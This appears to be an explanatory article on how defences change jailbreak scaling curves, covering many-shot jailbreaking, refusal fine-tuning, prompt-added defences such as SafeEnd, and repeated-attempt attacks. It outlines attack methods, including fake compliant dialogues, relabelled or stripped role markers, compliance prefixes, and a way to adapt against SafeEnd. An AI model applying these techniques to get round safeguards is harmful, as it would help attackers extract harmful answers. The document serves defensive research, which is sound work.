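# Do AI safety methods change how safety scales, or only add a constant?

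## Slopes, constants and floors in a safety scaling curve

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's performance to the amount of some resource used. The best-known ones predict how a language model's error falls as its developer adds training data, parameters or computation. More recently, researchers have fitted the same kind of equation to safety. Typically, a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker looks for a prompt (a "jailbreak") that gets a harmful answer anyway. The resource is then whatever the attacker uses for the attack or the developer uses for defence.

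A safety method can change such a curve by altering how quickly safety declines as the attacker uses more resources, or by making every attack harder by some fixed factor without changing that rate. The difference matters most when attackers' resources are growing, and a single test result is not enough to tell the two effects apart.

### The equation

Most of these curves are power laws, sometimes with a term added:

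y = C·n^(−α) + K

Here y is a measure of safety and n is the resource. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used this form for attacks that fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. As a running example, let n be the number of harmful examples in the prompt, and let y be the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A y of 4 corresponds to a probability a little under 2%, a y of 1 to about 37%, and a y of 0 to certainty. A higher y is safer, and y falls as the attacker adds examples.

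Set K to zero for the moment. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The *constant*, C, is the height of that line at n = 1. A larger C lifts the whole line without tilting it. The *slope*, α, is the exponent, and it sets how steeply the line descends. A defender wants α small, because on a nearly flat line extra examples gain the attacker very little. The *floor*, K, is the value that y approaches and never passes. A positive K bends the line so that it levels off. (Many papers call C the intercept. "Offset" is a riskier word, since some authors mean C by it, while Anil and colleagues mean K.)

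Suppose that C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that the model fails when y falls to 1. Real models have no such sharp threshold, so y = 1 stands for whatever chance of harm the tester cares about. The model then fails at 16 examples, where 4/√n = 1. Doubling C to 8 moves that point to 64 examples. Keeping C at 4 and halving α to 0.25 moves it to 256.

The general rule comes from solving the equation for n at a chosen level y*:

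n* = (C / (y* − K))^(1/α)

Multiplying C by m raises the required effort n* by a factor of m^(1/α). This factor is the defence's *cost multiplier*, or how many times more effort the attacker needs to reach the same result. With α = 0.5, doubling C gives a multiplier of 2² = 4, which is the step from 16 to 64. The same doubling gives 16 with α = 0.25 and 1,024 with α = 0.1. So on a shallow slope, a defence that changes only the constant, even modestly, can put an attack out of reach of anyone with an ordinary budget.

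By contrast, halving the slope α squares the required effort if C and the target stay the same and K is zero. An attack that needed 16 examples would need 256, and one that needed 1,000 would need a million. The multiplier on effort therefore grows with the effort the attack originally needed, instead of staying fixed.

At any one target, though, the two kinds of gain can look identical. Quadrupling C in the running example also moves the breaking point from 16 to 256. Only measurements at several targets can distinguish them, as in this table of the number of harmful examples each curve requires.

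| Curve | To reach y = 1 (37% chance of the harmful answer) | To reach y = 0.5 (61%) | To reach y = 0.1 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 16 | 64 | 1,600 |
| C doubled to 8 | 64 | 256 | 6,400 |
| C quadrupled to 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 25,600 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 256 | 4,096 | 2,560,000 |
| K raised to 0.5 | 64 | never | never |

Doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples in every column. Halving α means the attacker needs 16 times as many in the first column, 64 times in the second and 1,600 times in the third. A multiplier that stays flat across the columns therefore points to a constant, and one that rises points to a slope (or to a floor, where the rise has no limit). Fine-tuning against these long prompts seems to have produced a flat multiplier, since Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that it "merely delayed" the attack.

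The last row could be misleading. At y = 1, a floor of 0.5 has exactly the same effect as doubling C. For y below 0.5, the floor stops the attack at any prompt length, but this is not a complete defence because the harmful answer still has a 61% chance. A floor protects people only if it is above the level at which harm begins.

Floors also make slopes hard to read. With K = 0.5, the example curve passes through 4.5 at one harmful example, 2.5 at four, 1.5 at 16, 1 at 64, 0.75 at 256 and 0.625 at 1,024. The *local slope*, the steepness between two neighbouring measurements on logarithmic axes, is 0.42 between one example and four, 0.29 between 16 and 64, and 0.13 between 256 and 1,024, although α is 0.5 throughout. A researcher with only the middle points could fit a straight line to them fairly well and report a slope that is much too shallow. When no single exponent fits, it is safer to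 report a list of local slopes.

The constant C is the height of the curve at n = 1, so it depends on the units of n. If n counts individual arithmetic operations, n = 1 is many orders of magnitude away from any measurement, and a slight change in the fitted slope changes the fitted C greatly. Dividing n by a reference amount within the measured range fixes this, because C is then the height of the curve within that range.

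### Four horizontal axes

Studies of safety scaling put four different quantities on the horizontal axis:

- attack effort, which is what an attacker spends, in attempts, in examples or in computation;
- defence compute, which is the computation a developer spends on making the model robust, including the search for attacks to train on;
- model size, usually the number of parameters;
- reasoning length, the amount of intermediate text a model writes before it answers.

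A claim that some method "changes the slope" is incomplete until it names the axis, because one method can change the slope on one axis and only the constant on another. The running example shows how. Take a family of models that all have α = 0.5 but whose constants differ with size, and a defence that halves α for every one of them. Plotted against attack effort, the defence has plainly changed the slope. Now hold the prompt at 16 examples and plot y against model size instead. Before the defence each model sits at C/√16, or C/4. Afterwards each sits at C/16^0.25, or C/2. Every point has doubled, so the curve against model size has moved up without tilting at all. (If α itself varied with size, the second plot would tilt too.)

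Real measurements show something similar. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs built to make it fail. They worked mainly with classifiers, such as spam filters, built from two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. For each size of Pythia, they plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate on the spam task against the compute used for adversarial training. The line rose with a slope below one, so a developer who doubled the defence compute forced the attacker to use more compute, but less than twice as much. Across model sizes, however, adversarial training behaved much like a constant, because large and small models gained about proportionally from it, and large models that started with a lead kept it without widening it.

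Even on a single axis, whether larger models are harder to break can depend on whether attack effort is measured in iterations or compute. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed roughly the same number of attack iterations before they failed. The larger ones always took more compute to attack, because every iteration involves running the model. To compare sizes more fairly, the researchers divided the attacker's compute by the compute used to pretrain the target model.

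### Attack success rate

Instead of a log-likelihood, many experiments report *attack success rate*, the share of attacked requests or inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For their classifiers, Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, since other failures might reflect incompetence. For open-ended harmful requests, they used another language model as the judge and counted only requests that the tested model had refused at first.

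A success rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a linear scale distorts changes near either end. If an attack's odds of success (successes per failure) are n/1,000 after n steps, every tenfold increase in steps multiplies the odds by ten. The success rate is about 1% at 10 steps, 9% at 100, 50% at 1,000, 91% at 10,000 and 99% at 100,000. Plotted on a linear scale, these rates make it look as if the attack barely works at first, then suddenly improves and levels off.

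If a defence then makes the attacker use ten times as many steps to reach any given success rate, a tester who uses 1,000 steps sees the rate drop from 50% to 9% and reports a large improvement. With 10 steps, the rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, less than one percentage point. With 100,000 steps, it drops from 99% to 91%, and the defence looks close to useless. The multiplier is ten in all three cases, so much of the apparent disagreement between tests of the same defence could come solely from how many steps each tester used.

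The remedy that Howe and colleagues adopted is to plot the logarithm of the odds. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attacker's compute, they fit

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀(κ) + b

When ρ is small, this reduces to ρ ≈ 10^b·κ^a, an ordinary power law with slope a. When ρ is close to 100%, the failure rate also follows a power law, 1 − ρ ≈ 10^(−b)·κ^(−a). So a acts as the slope and b as the constant along the whole curve, including the stretches that a linear plot flattens. (In the imaginary attack above, a = 1 and b = −3.) When they compared model sizes at one attack strength per task, they ran ten iterations of their main attack on three of the classification tasks and two on the other three, to keep the results away from 0% and 100%.

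Log-likelihood avoids the problem at the low end in another way. Anil and colleagues preferred it because it shows a change in the model even when successful attacks are too rare to count. In the running example, doubling C cuts the chance of a harmful answer after one example from 1.8% to 0.03%. A tester who sampled a hundred answers would probably see one or two successes before the change and none after it, and could not tell whether the new rate was 0.03% or a thousand times lower. The drawback is that log-likelihood covers only the harmful answers the researchers wrote down in advance, and a model may be harmful in many other ways.

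### The precedent from ordinary machine learning

Researchers had asked the same question about accuracy well before anyone drew these curves for jailbreaks. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on slices of their training sets, each about twice the size of the last. Here y is error and n is the amount of training data, so the preferences reverse, and a developer wants a steep slope and a low constant.

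Error followed a power law in all four fields. Better model designs and better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training) mostly shifted the curve down without changing its exponent. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, about 0.066, and two speech recognisers with different designs both had an exponent of about 0.30. For models that predict text character by character, switching from a simple optimiser, SGD, to Adam lowered error by about 5%, with exponents of 0.0936 and 0.0954. By the m^(1/α) rule, Adam needed only roughly 58% of the data to reach the same error as SGD.

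The exponent in those experiments depended on how error was measured. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 when only their first guess counted and 0.49 when any of their top five guesses could be right, so slopes from safety studies that score harm differently are not directly comparable. Floors depended on model size. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Each had reached the limit for its size, and a larger model could improve further. An apparent floor in a safety curve may likewise be specific to the set-up tested.

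Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed an exponent, but they did not claim it was impossible. None of their language models was a Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared small Transformers with the older recurrent networks and found that the Transformers' saving in compute rose from 7.9 times at a lenient error target to 29 times at a stricter one. Most of the post-2017 Transformer refinements that they tested changed only the constant.

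The clearest recent case comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They made a Transformer deeper partway through its training by copying a block of its layers. To match the grown model, a standard Transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute at a budget of 10^18 operations and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. To check that the trend continued, they trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters at about eight times the largest budget used in the fit, and its error was slightly below the prediction. Other changes in the same experiments gave multipliers that stayed roughly constant. For example, the multiplier for a standard Transformer with more layers for its width was about 1.08 at every budget.

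The method did change the slope, but its advantage grew slowly with compute. A hundredfold increase in compute widened the advantage by about a fifth, less than the 30% advantage it already had at the smallest budget. The change in slope also depended on training settings. One of the variants that Chen and colleagues tested, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds an earlier signal back in, had a better exponent than the standard design only when they tuned its settings separately instead of reusing the standard model's.

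## Refusal training against long prompts of harmful examples

Refusal training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anil and colleagues studied its effect on many-shot jailbreaking, the attack in the running example above. They separated the effect into a slope and a constant, and found that training changed only the constant. In a later experiment on a smaller model, training also flattened the slope.

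### The attack and its curve

The harmful examples are exchanges in a fake conversation between a user and an assistant, and n is the number of examples. The attacker puts the real question at the end and sends everything as a single prompt. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. On requests involving deception, it gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time after four examples, 18% after 32, 37% after 64 and 73% after 205. Requests for violent or hateful content succeeded less often, but still got harmful answers 39% of the time after 205 examples.

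The negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers followed the power law C·n^(−α) + K on every task the researchers tried. The exponent α was similar across four categories of harmful request, although their content and success rates differed considerably. The researchers also changed the format of the fake conversation by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes left α roughly the same but seemed to lower C, which helps the attacker. C may have dropped because safety training had mostly covered the usual labels.

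The attack looks like a special case of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 worked examples from six harmless question sets, covering logic, trivia and common sense, and its error also fell as a power law in the number of examples.

They offer a simplified model of why this might happen. Suppose the network condenses each example into a vector, and one attention head (a component that carries information from one part of the text to another) passes on the average of those vectors, h. The answer depends on the examples only through h. If the examples are a random sample, h misses its long-run value v by a random error whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n. Now write the probability of a harmful answer as a function f(h) and expand it around v. The term proportional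 to the error averages to zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The term proportional to the squared error averages to something that shrinks as 1/n. So

average of f(h) ≈ f(v) + c/n

where c depends on how sharply f curves and how varied the examples are. This is a power law with an exponent of one and a limiting value f(v). The log-likelihood inherits the same exponent as long as f(v) is not zero. The derivation makes a power law unsurprising, but it always gives an exponent of one, whereas the measured exponents varied with the task and the model.

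Anil and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of several model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models had larger exponents, so their curves were steeper and an attacker needed fewer examples to overcome their refusals.

The pattern did not hold on every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a single exponent fitted models of all sizes on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and size changed only the level at which the curve flattened. The same formula did not fit the results on questions that test for psychopathic traits.

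### Training against the attack

The paper uses "intercept" for both C and the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contains no examples. These move in opposite directions, so the paper describes training as increasing the intercept in the main text but decreasing it in a figure caption. Both descriptions refer to the same change, in which C rose and the model became safer against short prompts.

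Anil and colleagues first measured the curve at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using prompts that lead a model to insult its user. For reinforcement learning, they also used the deception requests. C rose during training, and α did not fall.

Part of that rise in C could have been an artefact, because reinforcement learning tends to change how concentrated a model's probabilities are, and this alone would alter the log-likelihood of a harmful answer. To check, the researchers rescaled the probabilities by varying the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.9. The most favourable temperature lowered C only slightly compared with how much reinforcement learning had raised it.

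The researchers then trained on the attack itself. The supervised version used prompts with one to ten examples, in every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and always ended with a harmless reply. They tested the result on prompts with up to 30 examples. Over roughly a billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one), C rose and the exponent α stayed about the same. For the reinforcement learning version, they trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replacing its usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten examples. C rose again and α did not change, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts. They also saw no significant shift in K.

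### When a delay is enough

If training changes only C, a long enough prompt still succeeds, so Anil and colleagues doubted that such training could be a long-term solution. But they conceded that it might be good enough for a model with a limited context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

The concession follows from the multiplier on the number of examples, m^(1/α). On a shallow curve, even a modest rise in C can make the attack need a longer prompt than the model accepts. How long this protection lasts depends on the size of the context window. The longest prompts in the harmful-request tests had 205 examples and came to nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens an example. If a defence multiplies the required number of examples by ten, the attacker needs 2,050 examples and about 700,000 tokens, which is too much for a window of 200,000 tokens but fits in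 a window of a million. Windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. A developer could keep the window short, but the model would then be less useful.

The attacker can also push C back down. One older jailbreak adds the opening words of a compliant answer, and when the researchers attached it to every example, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tested. Another, a string of characters optimised to make the model comply, helped a great deal when there were no examples but much less in long prompts. The cost multiplier works in both directions, so an attack that halves C cancels a defence that doubled it. (Resending the same prompt until one answer complies is a different way to spend effort, with a curve of its own.)

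### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery also worked on the Anthropic study. The two fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer, and the rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles. The attacks with harmful questions contained 8 to 49 fake exchanges, and those with insults contained 8 to 65.

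In half of the attacks, the fake conversation used invented labels instead of the special markers that show who is speaking in Llama's prompts. This imitates an attack on a service that sanitises user input by removing the real markers.

The tests used up to 48 fake exchanges and four sets of attacks. Harmful1 and Insults contained unseen examples from the same sources as the training data, while Harmful2 and Harmful3 came from other sources. For each set, Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood. Their published figures are consistent if each slope is the change per doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means longer prompts help the attacker.

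| Attack set | Original model, markers stripped | Fine-tuned model, markers left in | Fine-tuned model, markers stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002. On three of the four sets, the fine-tuned model's slope was zero or slightly positive, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. The exception was Harmful1, even though the model had trained on attacks from that source. The fine-tuned model's slope there was −0.011, half that of the original model with markers stripped. The original model's slope was steeper still with markers left in.

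On its own, stripping the markers flattened the original model's slope on the three sets of harmful questions. On Insults, it raised the curve but left the slope at −0.013.

The models' replies are consistent with this. Two language models judged whether each reply was appropriate. With 48 insulting examples and the markers left in, the original Llama replied appropriately 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, and the fine-tuned model 97% or 100%. On Harmful1, the original replied appropriately about 55% of the time and the fine-tuned model 98%. The fine-tuned model scored between 96% and 98% on Harmful1 with no examples, with four and with 48, so there was no sign that more examples made the attack stronger.

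The fine-tuned model's negative log-likelihood on Harmful1 still fell as examples were added, so Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many examples a jailbreak would need. They judged that jailbreaks on that set begin when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1.0. The model would reach that level at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the 8,192-token window they worked with.

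The estimate is very sensitive to the chosen level because the line is so flat. With markers stripped, the original model was already slightly below 1.0 at 48 examples, and the judges still found 99% of its replies appropriate. If jailbreaks begin at that lower level, the same line does not reach it until roughly 14,000 examples, about forty times as many as estimated.

### Why the results differ

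The most obvious difference is prompt length. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on prompts with up to 30, whereas the Llama tests stayed within the lengths used in training. A model could learn to resist attacks of the lengths it was trained on but still fail against longer ones, and the Llama tests could not have shown this.

However, this simple explanation based on length cannot be complete. The Claude tests included prompts of one to ten examples, and Anil and colleagues do not report a flatter curve over that range followed by a drop. Perhaps ten examples sway a model too little for it to learn much from training to resist them. The finished Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers only about 1% of the time or less after eight examples, while the original Llama almost always followed the pattern of 48 insulting ones. This explanation for the missing drop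 is a guess, and a weaker one for the reinforcement learning run, which started from an earlier and probably more easily swayed version of the model.

The amount of training does not explain the difference either. Llama's 4,000 training examples could have contained at most about 33 million tokens, compared with about a billion in the supervised Claude experiment.

Model size might matter, because larger models often have steeper curves under this attack. Ackerman and Panickssery trained one model, with 8 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the same training would flatten the curve of a much larger model.

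Another difference is that Anil and colleagues summed the negative log-likelihood over every token of the harmful answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token. This should not matter much if the answers have a fixed length, because dividing by that length lowers C and leaves the slope unchanged.

How the fits treat the floor, K, could matter more. The equation fitted to Claude includes K, but the straight line fitted to Llama does not, so a rise in K could have looked like a flatter slope. Either change would help the defender, and Anil and colleagues name these as the two things an effective solution could achieve. Whichever parameter changed, the judges' verdicts show that the protection was real up to 48 examples.

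Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might turn downwards in longer prompts. They think this is unlikely, partly because the Anthropic curves kept the same slope into the hundreds of examples. But those curves came from models that had not trained on long attacks, so they are weak evidence about a model that had. A much better test would train on prompts up to one length, test at several times that length, and fit α and K separately, ideally at several model sizes.

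The claim that fine-tuning can change only the constant seems too strong for now, because fine-tuning flattened the curve of one small model over the prompt lengths in its training data. Anil and colleagues had already written that their results did not rule out success from qualitative changes to fine-tuning.

### The effect on useful in-context learning

A model that ignored all the examples in its prompt would be immune to this attack but much less useful. Anil and colleagues worried that if the same internal mechanism drives both harmful and ordinary in-context learning, a defence might have to damage ordinary learning to stop the harmful kind.

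Their targeted training flattened the curve for harmless examples instead of the one that needed flattening, for harmful examples. Before training, the more harmless exchanges a prompt contained, the more likely a harmless answer became. After enough supervised training this effect disappeared, while harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely. The model may still have been able to learn from examples. It had been trained to give harmless answers whatever the prompt contained, so adding harmless examples could make little further difference.

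Ackerman and Panickssery tested more directly whether the fine-tuned Llama could still learn from examples in its prompt. They showed it strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "even" and "odd". It had to work out the rule from between one and 64 examples, without instructions, and it did as well as the original model. So a model can learn to disregard a long run of harmful examples and still pick up a new rule from harmless ones, at least when the rule is this simple and the training data includes some number puzzles. A harder test would use examples that are unpleasant but legitimate, such as a prompt in which a novelist gives fifty lines of a villain's dialogue and asks for another.

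Other side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation test stayed about the same. In long, ordinary conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies in side-by-side comparisons.

The researchers also tried training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful lines as well as its own refusals, hoping it would learn to tell the two speakers apart. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might also have been learning the harmful behaviour.

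### Defences added to the prompt

A developer can also add text to each incoming prompt without changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues warned Claude 2.0, in a paragraph before the user's text, that the question might be a trick, and added a short reminder after the text. At 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Placing 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 54%.

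The fall to 2% is the largest improvement in the paper, and success stayed low at every length tested, from 8 examples to 205. However, these results don't show whether the warning changed the slope. Without a warning, attacks on Claude 2.0 succeeded about 2% of the time at 16 examples, averaged across the four categories of request. If the warning only made the attacker use 13 times as many examples, the attack would reach that 2% at about 205 examples instead. Success would then look flat, at 2% or less, over the whole tested range, but would climb back to about 61% at around 2,600 examples. Nobody fitted an exponent to the warned model, so such a delay remains possible. The researchers left any downside for ordinary users to later work.

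*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer defence of this type, called SafeEnd. It adds one fixed exchange after the user's question, in which someone asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant refuses.

The idea comes from a theory of why the attack works. Chen and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as each processed the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful requests. They drifted steadily as examples were added, and by 16 they lay among those for harmless requests. The researchers interpret each example as acting like a small, temporary step of fine-tuning on harmful data. A refusal should then act as a step in the opposite direction. That step should be large because safety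 training has already taught the model to respond to many kinds of harmful request in the same way.

The mathematics supports this less well than the drift does. The formula for the shift in activations averages the effects of N examples. Unless the assumed step size grows with N, an average of similar examples levels off as N increases, so the formula does not explain why the attack would keep getting stronger. It does not predict an exponent either.

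A second difficulty is that Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so an exchange placed after the question cannot change the activations for the question itself, only those computed later.

The effect depended strongly on where the refusal was placed in the prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the undefended Llama gave harmful answers 63.5% of the time. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. The small drop at the start matches the weak result that Anil and colleagues got from refusals placed there. The pattern also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the refusal being the last thing the model reads before it answers.

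The benefit held as the attack grew, at least up to 256 harmful examples. Chen and colleagues measured the attack's success rate on four models, using from 32 to 256 examples.

| Model | Without the defence | With the defence, 32 to 256 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | peaked at 63.5%, at 64 examples | no more than about 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rose from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256 | no more than about 3.5% |
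| Gemini 2.5 Flash | rose to 10.7% at 256 | no more than about 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | rose to 12.1% at 256 | no more than about 2.5% |

(The paper's main comparison gives the same 63.5% and 39.5% for undefended Llama and Qwen but labels them as results for 32 examples. For Qwen, at least, both labels cannot be right.)

Attacks on undefended Qwen succeeded 22% of the time with 32 examples, while attacks on defended Qwen succeeded at most about 3.5% of the time with 256. If SafeEnd only multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, the multiplier for Qwen must therefore be more than eight. The data could also fit a flatter slope or a floor, because all three would give a low and nearly level line over this range. Chen and colleagues did not fit a power law, and Llama's undefended success rate did not rise consistently.

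SafeEnd only slightly worsened Llama's performance in ordinary use. Its score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8, and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests on one test went from 9.0% to 9.2%. It is less certain how well SafeEnd would work against people who know about it, since the researchers left further tests with adaptive attackers to future work. Someone who knew that every prompt would end with a refusal could, for example, fill the fake conversation with exchanges in which the assistant refuses one question and then answers the next.

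## Repeated attempts on a refusal-trained model

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth attempt. Let n now be the number of attempts at each request, and let y be the failure rate, the share of harmful requests the model has still not answered after n attempts. A 2024 study of repeated attempts found power laws with similar slopes but different constants across most models.

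*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where such a power law comes from and what sets its slope. The explanation also shows what a defence would have to do to change it.

### From one request to many

Suppose each attempt at the same request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which shrinks exponentially with n and therefore faster than any power law. If p is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts all fail and a 0.004% chance that 1,000 do.

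Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on recorded attacks against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The chance that every attempt failed did fall exponentially for each request, but the average over all requests followed a power law for most models. The same thing happened when small language models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems.

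The average behaves differently because p varies enormously between requests. After n attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on requests with p well above 1/n and failed on those with p well below it. So y is close to the share of requests with p below about 1/n, and the slope depends on how quickly that share shrinks as n grows.

The theorem makes this exact. Suppose that, for small p, the density of requests at success chance p is D·p^(b−1), where D and b are positive numbers. Then for large n

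y ≈ D·Γ(b)·n^(−b)

The slope is b and the constant is D·Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(1) is 1 and Γ(0.5) is about 1.77). Adding up the density from zero to a small threshold x shows roughly where this formula comes from. The share of requests below x is (D/b)·x^b, and setting x to 1/n gives (D/b)·n^(−b), which has the right slope. The constant differs slightly because the cut-off at 1/n is gradual, so some requests just below it have been answered and some just above it have not.

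Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with slope b arises only if the density near zero has this form.

When b is 1, the requests' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly near zero, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unanswered. When b is 0.5, more of those chances are close to zero, so the same increase in attempts still leaves about a third as many unanswered. A defender therefore wants a small b, which means that many requests are almost impossible to get answered. Llama 3 8B had no such group of requests. Attackers eventually succeeded on every request in the test set, and the share left unanswered fell faster than any power law.

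So b depends on the test set as well as the model. If the hardest requests were dropped, the curve would steepen even though the model hadn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers find power laws interesting and report them.

The average also describes a population of requests. For someone who wants one particular answer, the relevant curve is the exponential one for that request, which depends only on that request's p.

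### What a defence has to change

In a hypothetical model, the share of requests with a success chance below x is √x. One request in ten then has a chance below 1%, and one in a hundred has a chance below 0.01%. The slope b is 0.5, and y is about 0.89/√n.

If a defence divides every success chance by ten, the effect is the same as dividing the number of attempts by ten, because y depends on p and n almost entirely through their product. In general, if a defence multiplies every success chance by c, the attacker needs 1/c times as many attempts to reach any given failure rate, and b is unchanged. The constant rises by a factor of c^(−b), which is √10, or about 3.2, when c is one tenth. Applying the m^(1/α) rule to 3.2 gives the same tenfold increase in attempts.

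Another defence could permanently block a random 5% of requests and leave the rest alone. The attacker's failure rate would then level off at 5% as attempts increase.

A defence changes the slope only if it reshapes the distribution of success chances near zero. For example, squaring every success chance would turn 50% into 25% and 1% into 0.01%. The share of requests with a success chance below x would become the fourth root of x, so b would fall to 0.25. The table gives the failure rate under each defence.

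| Defence | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Attempts needed to succeed on 99% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 7,900 |
| Every chance divided by ten | 74% | 28% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 79,000 |
| 5% of requests made impossible | 31% | 13% | 7.7% | 5.8% | never |
| Every chance squared | 50% | 29% | 16% | 9.1% | 67 million |

After ten attempts, more requests remain unanswered with dividing by ten than with squaring, so a tester who stopped there would prefer dividing by ten. After 100 attempts, the two leave about the same number unanswered. After 10,000, squaring leaves more than three times as many unanswered as dividing by ten does.

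A defence can reduce the success chance more for some requests than for others without changing the overall slope, b. If it lowers each chance by some factor between 2 and 100, the new curve lies between the old curve shifted by a factor of 2 and the old curve shifted by a factor of 100, so its overall slope is still b. To change b, the reduction factor must grow without limit as the success chance p approaches zero, which means the defence must help most on the requests where the model was already safest. Squaring each success chance would do this, because it reduces p by a factor of 1/p.

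A defence can easily lower the success rate on the first attempt but barely change it after many attempts. Suppose a developer finds every request with a success chance above 10% and lowers that chance to exactly 10%. The success rate on the first attempt falls from 33% to 8%, which would look excellent in a standard test. After 100 attempts, the success rate is practically the same as with no defence, because a request with a 10% chance per attempt almost always succeeds at least once. Training on attacks that have already worked may have a similar effect, since most of the examples come from the requests that are easiest to attack.

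### Measured slopes

There is very little evidence on whether any real defence changes the exponent b. The best hint concerns circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. In an online discussion, researchers on the 2024 study wrote that circuit breaking changed the exponent "a bit" compared with Llama 3. They contrasted this with training against many-shot attacks, which left the slope unchanged. They also expected filters on a model's inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, but had not yet measured this.

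The remark about circuit breaking is based on comparing two curves in a figure. If the comparison was with Llama 3 8B, one of those curves was not a power law, so it had no single exponent. Given the theorem, a plausible explanation is that circuit breaking made it nearly impossible to get the model to comply with some requests, when no requests had been that hard before. Confirming this would require the distribution of success chances before and after the training.

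Such distributions are cheaper to estimate than one might expect. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the range from 0 to 1. The failure rate for large n is then

y ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·n^(−α)

so α alone sets the slope, and β enters only the constant. (In one passage they write that risk grows faster when α is small, but their formula gives the reverse.) They made 100 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests, fitted the distribution, and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

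A simpler method, which uses the observed success frequencies directly, was off by 12 points. It treats a request that failed 100 times as impossible, so it wrongly predicts that some requests will keep failing however many attempts are made. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid this by counting the requests that never succeeded and fitting a distribution that assigns the right share of requests to success rates too low to observe. On synthetic data, their estimate of the slope had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit.

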